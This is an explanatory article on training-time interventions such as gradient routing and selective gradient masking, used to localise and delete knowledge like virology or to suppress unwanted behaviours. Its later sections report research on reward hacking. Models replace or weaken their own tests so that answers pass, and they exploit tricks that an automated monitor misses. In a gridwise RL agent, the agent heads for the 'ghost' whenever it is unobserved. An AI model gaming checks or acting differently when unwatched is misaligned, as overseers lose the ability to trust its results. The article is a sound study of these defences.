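# Intervening on a neural network's internals during training to control what it learns

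## What does it mean to intervene on a model's internals during training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values. Developers mostly control training from outside the network, by choosing the data and how to score the network's outputs, then letting an optimisation algorithm find values that score well. Other methods intervene inside the network while that algorithm is running. Some control which part of the network stores a body of knowledge, so that a developer can delete that part later. Others control which concepts the network can use to fit its training data. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, and the usual motive is safety. For example, a developer might want a model with knowledge of biology but not of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or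 might want to train a model on flawed examples without it learning the flaw.

### How a network learns

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. They connect neurons, which are simple units arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. Parameters hold what the network has learned and stay the same from one input to the next, but activations exist only while the network processes a particular input. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

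A loss function then turns the output into a single number that measures how wrong it was. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and rises to 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which starts from random weights, then repeatedly draws some data, computes the loss, and subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant called the learning rate. In symbols, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \partial L /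 \partial \theta$.

Backpropagation computes all these gradients in one backward sweep, from the loss towards the input. If an activation $v$ feeds directly into later quantities $u$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{u} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If a weight $w$ carries an activation $a$ into a neuron whose summed input is $z$, the gradient for $w$ is $a \cdot \partial L / \partial z$, where $a$ comes from the forward pass and $\partial L / \partial z$ from the backward pass. Setting either factor to zero on a training example stops that example from changing $w$. Setting $a$ to zero also changes the network's output, while setting $\partial L / \partial z$ to zero does not. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that modifies the backward factor.

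### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, and the methods touch three of their parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe the architecture as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token position the stream holds one long vector. Every layer adds to it:

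$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in (the formula leaves out some rescaling steps).

The attention module consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes how much one position should draw on the others, and brings in information from them accordingly. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. The entries of the wide middle vector are the MLP neurons. MLPs often retrieve facts, so they are an obvious place to try to store a body of knowledge.

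Because the residual stream is a sum, a developer can set the output of one head or neuron to zero and leave the other terms in place. This is called ablation. Later layers then receive a different input, so they may work worse.

Individual neurons are poor units of meaning because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concept directions. A concept direction is a vector $v$ such that the activations lie further along $v$ when the concept is present. A simple estimate of $v$ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Barez and colleagues caution that any such finding may be incomplete. For example, even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

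### Pretraining, fine-tuning and "mid-training"

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a massive, varied body of text. Post-training follows and uses data that is often narrower in topic and orders of magnitude smaller. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a chosen dataset.

Here, "mid-training" means during training, at any stage. Developers also use the word for a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this stage has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase, typically with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. *ReMiT* (2026) also characterises it by a rapid fall in the learning rate to nearly zero.

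### Why the loss leaves the inside open

The main reason to intervene on a network's internals during training is that many different networks can fit the same data equally well, with the same loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on the ordinary test but differently on tests designed to probe how they reached their answers.

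For example, the task in Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset's makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the original training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The background suggests the wrong answer only in the other 5% of each class, so those images are the only evidence in the data against using the background.

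Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, removed even that evidence by building a version with 2,066 training birds in which class and background always agree. A classifier can then reach the same training loss by recognising either the bird or the water. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, on these images and tested it with every bird on both backgrounds. Accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score about zero there, and one that used only the bird would score close to 100%, so ordinary training seems to have produced a mixture of the two that nobody chose.

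Fel and colleagues then penalized the classifier for using an internal direction for "water versus land". Worst-case accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. They had estimated the direction from 128 images of 64 birds, each shown once on water and once on land, without using the labels for the type of bird. These pairs showed which part of the picture was background, which the training labels did not.

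For birds, a developer who has such pairs might as well label them and add them to the training data. Intervening on the model's internals is easier to justify when there is no counterexample to add. Fel and colleagues point out that a language model can become sycophantic because of patterns across a whole set of human preference data, with no single example responsible.

The two Waterbirds classifiers compute different things, but the loss also leaves open where in the network a computation happens. As Barez and colleagues note, different parameter settings can implement the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. The loss doesn't favour keeping knowledge of virology in one block of neurons over scattering it through the whole network. This can make the knowledge harder to remove later,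 but it also means that a developer may be able to choose where it is stored without hurting performance much.

### Two aims

Interventions during training fall between two more familiar ways of controlling what a model knows, data filtering and post-hoc unlearning. Data filtering removes unwanted text before training, but it is hard to decide what to remove when information has both harmless and harmful uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty even though it favours filtering. Post-hoc unlearning changes the finished model, but the knowledge comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning, with recovery rates above 88%.

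One aim of intervening on a model's internals during training is to control where it stores knowledge. The model still learns the unwanted material, but in parameters that the developer has set aside and can ablate. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes an advantage over filtering: the developer can keep two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

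The other aim is to control which concepts the learning signal can use. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for understanding models, gives the example of texts in which the writer does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also picks up the pirate talk. With ordinary training, the model learns both or neither. Control over concepts would let it learn the mathematics without the pirate talk, and nobody would have to write new data.

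The two aims suit different stages of training. It is easiest to choose where knowledge is stored before the model has learned it, so most storage experiments are pretraining runs. Controlling concepts requires concepts that can already be found in the activations, so Goodfire expects most of the early benefit in post-training, when most of the model's internal structure has formed. A storage method has worked if ablating the chosen part of the network removes the capability and further training doesn't restore it, whereas a concept method has worked if the model behaves well on inputs where the concept no longer predicts the right answer, such as a picture of a waterbird in a forest.

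### Forerunners

Both aims are older than the current methods. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, an influential early tool for controlling concepts. The goal was to train a network on labelled data of one kind and have it work on data of another kind, so its internal features should not differ between the two. The method adds a second classifier that uses those features to try to tell the two kinds of data apart. A layer between the features and this classifier does nothing in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The gradient that improves the second classifier therefore also changes the features in the opposite direction, making the two kinds of data harder to tell apart.

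Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how well this works. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets and used gradient reversal to remove information about the author's race, with dialect as a proxy. The data was balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without any intervention, a classifier could predict race from the network's activations with 64.5% accuracy, although the sentiment task did not require that information. With gradient reversal, the adversary reached only 49.0%. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the same activations, with the same architecture and data, it reached 56.0%, and on tweets not used in the adversarial training it reached 59.7%. Gradient reversal had removed some of the information about race, but the rest remained in a form the adversary no longer detected,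 so a developer watching only the adversary's score would have missed it.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) is the strictest forerunner of methods for controlling storage. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it for privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. They require unlearning to be exact, meaning that it must produce the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data. SISA achieves this by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions, for instance by majority vote. When someone requests a deletion, only the model trained on their data has to be retrained, starting from a checkpoint saved before training reached that data.

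With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Each model trains on only a twentieth of the data and shares nothing with the others, which lowers accuracy on hard tasks. Starting from pretrained models reduces the drop in accuracy.

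In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave up some of that isolation. They pretrained language models on text from eight sources, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit, and replaced every MLP with eight parallel copies, one "expert" per source. Each training document passed through only its source's expert, but all documents shared the attention modules and input embeddings. A developer can drop a source by switching off its expert.

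Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In their smallest model, switching off an expert raised average perplexity on its source from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model trained without that source. Most of what the model had learned about each source therefore seems to have been stored in its expert. For web text and news, the model with the missing expert did even worse than the one trained without that data. But perplexity doesn't measure how quickly further training would bring the material back. Every source had also shaped the shared attention weights, so the researchers offer "no guarantee of having fully forgotten content from the removed domain".

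## How does gradient routing decide where a model stores what it learns?

DEMix separates sources of text by sending each document through the expert for its source. Gradient routing also reserves part of the network for a body of knowledge, but it sends every data point through the whole network and varies only the backward pass.

Suppose a developer wants to be able to delete a model's knowledge of virology. The developer sets aside some neurons to hold that knowledge, and the weights of those neurons are the designated parameters. Texts about virology are the forget data, and all other texts are the retain data. When the model trains on a virology paper, all its neurons contribute to the prediction, but ideally only the designated parameters change.

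### Masking the backward pass

Backpropagation sums one term for every later quantity $u$ that an activation $v$ feeds into, and Cloud and colleagues put a weight on each term. For data point $i$, the routed derivative is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where $\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}$ is a number the developer chooses for the connection from $v$ to $u$. The tilde marks a derivative that already includes any such weights further along the network.

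If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient at that connection, and a weight of 0.5 halves it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so the parameters behind the connection change in the direction that makes the prediction worse. Gradient reversal is the special case in which one connection has the weight $-\lambda$ for every data point. Because the formula is recursive, a zero also affects earlier neurons, and any that influence the loss only through the blocked connection get no gradient.

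Choosing a weight for every connection and every data point would be hopeless, so Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers and sort the data into a few groups. In PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output and `mask` holds the chosen weights. The stop-gradient function `detach()` returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. The two terms always add up to `act` in the forward pass. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so the gradient is multiplied by `mask`.

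For example, if an activation is 3 and its mask is 0, the line computes 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3. Later layers receive the same value as they would without the mask, but the weights that produced the 3 get no gradient through it. With a mask of −0.75, the sum is −0.75 × 3 + 1.75 × 3, which is again 3, but the gradient's sign flips and its size shrinks by a quarter. The extra computation is negligible next to a transformer's matrix multiplications.

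Masking a neuron's activation stops updates to the weights leading into the neuron, but not to the weights leading out of it, which lie on the other side of the mask. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point to these outgoing weights as a way for forget data to affect the rest of the network. They add that masking activations distorts the gradients of earlier layers, which harms performance on retain data. Their version masks the parameters' gradients directly.

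### Absorption

Gradient routing needs labels that say which data is forget data. A developer who has those labels could simply filter out the labelled data, so why bother with routing? The answer from Cloud and colleagues is that labels are rarely complete, and that routing the labelled part also draws in much of the unlabelled part. They call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

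1. Routing some of the forget data to the designated parameters creates features there that are useful for a broader range of data.
2. These features are active on related data that carries no label, where they reduce the prediction error.
3. With less error left to correct, the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show how this works. Both start at zero, and $b$ is the designated parameter. The prediction is $a + b$, and the right answer on forget data is 1. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2$, so the gradient for either weight is minus the error. With a step size of 0.5, any weight that is free to change moves by half the current error.

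The first example is labelled forget data, so only $b$ changes, from 0 to 0.5. The second is unlabelled forget data, so both weights can change. But the network already predicts 0.5, which leaves an error of only 0.5, and each weight increases by 0.25. Now $a$ is 0.25, $b$ is 0.75, and the prediction is 1. Further unlabelled examples change nothing because there is no error left. Deleting $b$ lowers the prediction to 0.25.

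Filtering would discard the labelled example and train on the unlabelled data. A filtered model has no part set aside for deletion, so let $a$ be the whole network. The error starts at 1, and $a$ goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1, so the filtered model ends up learning everything the developer wanted to keep out.

The order of the examples matters. If the unlabelled one came first, $a$ and $b$ would share the error equally, and deleting $b$ would leave 0.5. With two labelled examples first, $b$ would reach 0.75 before any unlabelled data, and $a$ would end at 0.125. This setup also favours gradient routing because $b$ is exactly as useful on the unlabelled data as on the labelled data. In a real network, $b$'s usefulness on the unlabelled data depends on how many features the two kinds of data share.

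The same two weights show why DEMix cannot absorb anything. Let $b$ be the forget expert, which alone handles labelled forget data, and let $a$ be the retain expert, which handles everything else. One labelled example takes $b$ to 0.5. But $b$ is not used on the unlabelled examples, so nothing it has learned reduces their error, and $a$ rises to 1, as it does with filtering. Deleting $b$ and using $a$ instead would improve the prediction on forget data from 0.5 to 1. In Cloud and colleagues' terms, DEMix localises both learning and computation, while gradient routing localises only learning.

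### Choosing where a feature goes

The simplest test used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder from scratch. This kind of network compresses each input, here to 32 numbers, and then reconstructs it. They used masks to direct what the network learned from digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and what it learned from digits 5–9 to the other half.

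To check the result, they trained two more decoders, which they call certificates. Each was trained to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half of the encoding, without changing the encoding. This is a demanding check, similar to the freshly trained classifier that found leftover information about race in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. The certificate for the half meant for 5–9 reconstructed those digits with an average pixel error of 0.08. Its error on digits 0–4 was 0.32, and it produced nearly the same image for all of them.

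Masking alone was not enough to achieve this. The loss also included an L1 penalty on the size of the encoding's entries and a penalty on correlations between its two halves. Without these penalties, the certificate performed about equally on both groups of digits. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so a network can encode both groups using many of the same features. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on only 5–9, a new decoder could reconstruct 0–4 from its encoding with an error of 0.08, the same as for the digits the autoencoder had been trained on.

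Filtering therefore fails here even with perfect labels. But an autoencoder trained only on 5–9 with an L1 penalty gave errors of 0.27 on 0–4 and 0.11 on 5–9, closing most of the gap with the routed result, so the penalty seems to cause much of the split. Similar masks also split the features of a 100-class image classifier into two groups of 50, but accuracy fell significantly. In rough checks, the drop came from the routing and not from the penalty.

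Cloud and colleagues tried routing a single token in a language model. They pretrained a transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Whenever the next token was " California", they masked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 on every dimension of the residual stream except one.

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final state of the residual stream with an output vector for that token. The output vector for " California" was the closest to the chosen dimension, as intended. The vectors for Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were also close, though nobody had routed those tokens. The 300 closest tokens also included "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", along with some that have no obvious connection to California, such as "parsed" and "villain". Shifting that dimension by a fixed amount during generation made the model mention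 California in four of five sample passages, compared with none of five without the shift.

This shows that a developer can choose where a concept will be represented, and that related concepts end up there too. It is weaker evidence for absorption, because language models tend to give related words similar output vectors anyway. Once California's vector lies along a dimension, Oregon's will probably point partly in the same direction. The test also doesn't measure how much the model knows about California outside that dimension. Measuring that requires deleting the designated part and testing what the model can still do.

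### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues built a procedure for doing this called Expand, Route, Ablate. Expand adds new neurons to the network, Route trains the network from scratch while masks steer learning from the forget data towards the new neurons, and Ablate deletes those neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on retain data then repair some of the damage.

The most thorough test of gradient routing used a transformer with 28 million parameters, pretrained on 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The data to be forgotten was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total. Each of the first five layers had 64 neurons added to its MLP.

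The masks varied from token to token, even within a labelled forget story. A word such as "the" is common in all stories, so training on it updated the whole network as usual. The word "tree" occurs only in forget stories, so the original neurons had a mask weight of −0.75 for it, which moved their incoming weights in the direction that made the word harder to predict. "Bird" was about four times as frequent in forget stories as in the others, and its mask weight fell between those for "the" and "tree".

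The comparison methods were data filtering, a version of DEMix, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The DEMix version had one expert for labelled forget stories and one for everything else, and the forget expert was deleted at the end. RMU fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on forget data move towards a random vector while its activations on retain data stay where they were.

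Cloud and colleagues then varied the share of forget stories that carried a label and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They measured how much the loss on forget stories rose, how much of that rise remained after a relearning test (fine-tuning on 64 forget stories), and how the loss on retain stories changed.

Whenever labelling was incomplete, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the forget loss more than any other method, both before and after the relearning test. This included filtering, which left the unlabelled forget stories in the training data. As in the two-weight example, deleting DEMix's forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories except at full labelling, because the retain expert had seen all the unlabelled forget stories and far more text overall. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing performed almost as well after Cloud and colleagues deleted them,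 so the effect came from the routing.

The routed model also got worse at retain stories, and routing more data made it worse still. That complicates the comparison with filtering, because a model that is worse at writing stories in general will also be worse at stories about trees. The negative mask weights complicate it further, because they train the original neurons to avoid certain words. A model could then appear to have forgotten trees when it has only learned not to mention them.

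Sample stories from the models illustrate this worry. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without forget stories writes fluently but treats the oak as a character, in one case a shiny man called Bob who shops for thread. The routed and ablated model writes broken sentences that mention squirrels on a branch. Given an opening about a girl called Lily, the same model writes that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing noun is very likely "tree", so the model seems to have set up a sentence that needs the word and then failed to produce it.

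Cloud and colleagues considered this possibility, describing a potential "tug of war" in which the original neurons lower the probability of the routed words and the added neurons raise it. Deleting the added neurons would then leave only the downward push, which by itself would make the ablated model especially bad at predicting the routed words. But in their preliminary measurements, the ablated model had a lower loss on those words than a model trained only on retain stories, and a higher loss on the other words in forget stories. Shilov and colleagues later found more direct evidence of absorption in their version of the method, where unlabelled forget examples mostly produced gradients in the designated parameters.

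When every forget story was labelled, gradient routing compared less favourably with the other methods. RMU raised the forget loss most at first, but the relearning test undid most of that increase. Filtering resisted relearning best. The routed model's loss after relearning was higher than RMU's, but it had also been higher before the removal step, because routing had made the whole model worse. After correcting for this, Cloud and colleagues found that their method only matched RMU.

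Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Cloud and colleagues, told an audience in October 2024 that the routed model did slightly worse than the filtered one on this test and much better than RMU. He seems to have meant the uncorrected losses. Applying RMU to the routed and ablated model gave more lasting unlearning than either method alone.

### Twenty words about viruses

The children's stories are an artificial problem, so Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They pretrained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus about half of the biology papers in the forget set of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "COVID", "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", and routed those to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, without labeling any documents. All other tokens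 updated the whole network, even in a paper about influenza.

They ablated the 80 neurons per layer, fine-tuned the model on general web text to repair it, and then trained it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers to test relearning. The figures below are increases in loss relative to the model before ablation.

| | Biology papers | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Right after ablation | +1.687 | +1.939 |
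| After repair and relearning | +0.182 | +0.032 |

Cloud and colleagues emphasise the final row. The model's perplexity rose by about 20% on biology papers and 3% on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens barely changed the increase in loss on biology papers (+0.171 instead of +0.182), so the model had also become worse at predicting other tokens.

But the first row shows that ablation alone harmed general text more than virology, and only after the repair was virology harmed more. The masks kept the 20 tokens from updating the other neurons, but general text could still update the designated ones, so the rest of the model had apparently come to rely on them (the problem of co-adaptation).

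The repair also used much more varied text than the relearning test. It ran for 32 steps of 128 passages each, or about 4 million tokens of general text, while the relearning test repeated the same two papers. A reader commenting on the post in which Cloud and colleagues announced the work objected that this difference naturally led to better recovery on general text.

Cloud and colleagues accepted the point and reran the test, retraining the ablated model on samples from its original training mix, which included some of the biology papers. Over 12 runs with different samples, loss on general text returned almost to its earlier level, while loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its earlier level. This test was fairer and showed a smaller effect, equal to a rise of about 10% in perplexity. The mix was still mostly general text, so the retraining still somewhat favoured general text over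 virology. There was also no filtered model of the same size to compare against, so it is hard to say how much of the model's virology knowledge a perfect removal would have taken away.

In the same discussion, Cloud and colleagues said that the method needed careful tuning of which tokens to route, how many neurons to set aside and what mask weights to use, and that it still noticeably worsened performance on retain data. They had also tried fine-tuning with it to remove knowledge a model already had, but could not get it to work. One of them suggested that once a model has formed its representations of concepts, it may be too late to move them.

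### Routing what an agent tries to do

In the last experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to localise a tendency instead of a body of knowledge. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond but can't always see which of the two it has reached. Each square has a fixed probability of being under oversight, and the agent can tell which squares are.

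No reward function can produce the right behaviour here, because without oversight, reaching the ghost looks the same as reaching the diamond and must get the same reward. Cloud and colleagues first trained an agent with a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for any other arrival. The trained agent went to the ghost 100% of the time when the ghost was nearer than the diamond and not under oversight.

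To apply gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two expert networks and a gate that mixes their outputs. The agent earned +1 for reaching either the diamond or the ghost square, with or without oversight. If it reached a diamond under oversight, masks let only the diamond expert learn from the episode, and a separate loss term trained the gate to favour that expert. If it reached a ghost under oversight, the same happened with the ghost expert. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network. After training, they fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert was active.

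The agent then headed for diamonds, including those without oversight. It did reasonably well with as little as 1% oversight, and with 5% it matched what the other methods achieved with six times as much. Training only on episodes with visible outcomes did not produce the right behaviour below 40% oversight, however long it lasted, because those episodes were not a representative sample.

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent that could see every outcome but learned from only 10% of its episodes, chosen at random. Early in training, this agent needed three to four times as many steps to match the routed agent at 10% oversight. It eventually outperformed the routed agent, partly because the routed agent would walk into a ghost on its shortest route to the diamond. Both the gate and the routing were necessary. With routing alone, the experts specialised early on, but on average the specialisation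 faded. With the gate alone, specialisation was unreliable.

The experiment depends on the diamond expert being able to run the agent by itself, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect to hold in general. They distinguish capabilities, such as working out a path to a ghost, from dispositions, such as choosing to follow it. Useful and harmful capabilities can be hard to separate because they overlap, as they do in defending and attacking computers. They speculate that dispositions are easier to separate but harder to deal with afterwards, because the remaining parts of the network may have to handle situations where they weren't in control during training. More training is the usual remedy, but it could bring the unwanted disposition back.

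Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied this problem in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The model is still learning this behaviour, so there are still updates to route, unlike in the attempt to fine-tune knowledge out of a finished model. They froze the pretrained model and added two sets of neurons to every MLP, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When an automatic monitor flagged an answer as a hack, only the forget adapter learned from it. Otherwise, both did. To make sure the model would work without the forget adapter, they also trained it with that adapter removed, on separate programming problems where it could not cheat.

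In the main task, the model had to combine given numbers into a sum that equalled a target, then return its solution and the code to test it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by weakening the rules in the test, which the monitor missed. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using the first trick but used the second in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it used the first trick in up to 38% of answers during training, but hardly cheated after they deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

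This is good evidence that routing avoids teaching a model to evade its monitor. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because tricks that the monitor missed never became common during the routed training. The obvious trick was still rewarded, so training did not push the model to find others.

Six smaller tasks with a 135-million-parameter model test absorption more directly. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed", and ordinary training produced plenty of both. Across the six tasks, Ward and colleagues found that routing the flagged hacks also suppressed the unflagged ones. But to keep performance up, they also penalised flagged answers the model gave without its forget adapter, so routing was not the only thing discouraging the hacks.

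## What happens to unwanted material that nobody labelled?

If unlabelled forget data ends up in the designated parameters, as Cloud and colleagues argued, a developer can tolerate an imperfect classifier. Their tests on children's stories did not settle this, because routing also made the whole model worse and the negative mask weights may have taught the model to avoid certain words. Shilov and colleagues built a cleaner version of the method, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), and measured how much the rest of the network learns from forget data that the labels miss. All their models were small transformers pretrained from scratch.

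### Three kinds of training data

SGTM sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. The weights into and out of them are the designated parameters, and all other weights are retain parameters. The developer then sorts the training data into three groups by how confident a classifier is about each text.

If the classifier labels a text as forget data with high confidence, the whole network predicts the text and backpropagation computes every gradient as usual. SGTM then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero before the optimiser uses them, so the text updates only the designated parameters.

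If the classifier labels a text as retain data with high confidence, SGTM sets the designated parameters to zero in the forward pass. The network has to predict the text without them, as it will after ablation. The designated parameters don't learn from the text either, because their heads and neurons output zero. This step is meant to prevent the co-adaptation that Cloud and colleagues found with virology, where the network's predictions on general text had come to depend on the neurons they later deleted.

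Everything else counts as unlabelled, and the network trains on it without masks. This was by far the largest group in both of Shilov and colleagues' main experiments on retain data. The group also includes any forget data that the classifier missed, which can therefore change every weight in the network.

### Masking weights instead of activations

Cloud and colleagues' activation masks leave a retain neuron's outgoing weights free to change on forget data. If the neuron has activation $a$ and an outgoing weight $w$ carries it into an entry $z$ of the residual stream, the gradient for $w$ is $a \cdot \partial L / \partial z$. A mask on $\partial L / \partial a$ changes neither factor. This is a large gap, because outgoing weights make up half of an MLP's weight matrices and a quarter of an attention module's. Cloud and colleagues also left some layers unmasked.

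Activation masks also distort the gradients of the designated parameters. For example, a designated neuron in layer 2 affects the loss partly through retain neurons in layer 5. If a mask blocks the gradient at layer 5, the gradient for the layer 2 neuron omits this path. SGTM finishes backpropagation before discarding the gradients of the retain parameters, so the designated parameters get the correct gradient and the outgoing weights of retain neurons get none.

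### Spanish stories among English ones

For the first test, Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, into Spanish. They pretrained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens, and treated Spanish as the forget data. The designated part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't, so they let both languages update the embeddings.

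The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could control the label error exactly by moving a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, which already held three quarters of the English stories.

A model can also seem to have forgotten something because it gives a few words very low probabilities, as with the missing "tree". To guard against this, they trained one extra number per token after ablation and before measuring the loss. Each number raises or lowers its token's score everywhere. This can undo a uniform drop in the scores of Spanish words, but it can't teach the model Spanish grammar.

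The filtered model learned more Spanish once even a few Spanish stories got through, and its loss on Spanish dropped sharply, whereas SGTM's changed little until about a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled. At every error rate above zero, SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering. It also beat the earlier form of gradient routing on both languages at every error rate.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM finished training with a higher English loss than the filtered model, about equal to what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. SGTM's Spanish loss was also higher, even when Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same English loss, so worse overall performance doesn't fully explain the difference. By the end of training, SGTM's Spanish loss almost equalled that of a model that had seen no Spanish stories.

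They then added the opposite error, in which the classifier labels English stories as Spanish. A filter discards these stories, while SGTM uses them to train parameters that the developer will delete. Across the full range of both errors, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. The advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. SGTM fell furthest behind filtering in English when the classifier was nearly perfect, so a developer with very good labels has little reason to use it.

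### Measuring leakage

A loss on Spanish doesn't say how much Spanish got into the retain parameters. To put this in more natural units, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For any ablated SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish would have produced the same loss in ordinary training. Leakage is

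$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens giving the same loss in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%.

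Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. The training data contained 718 million Spanish tokens, and a filter would have to remove about 99.87% of them to match an SGTM run whose labels covered only 80%.

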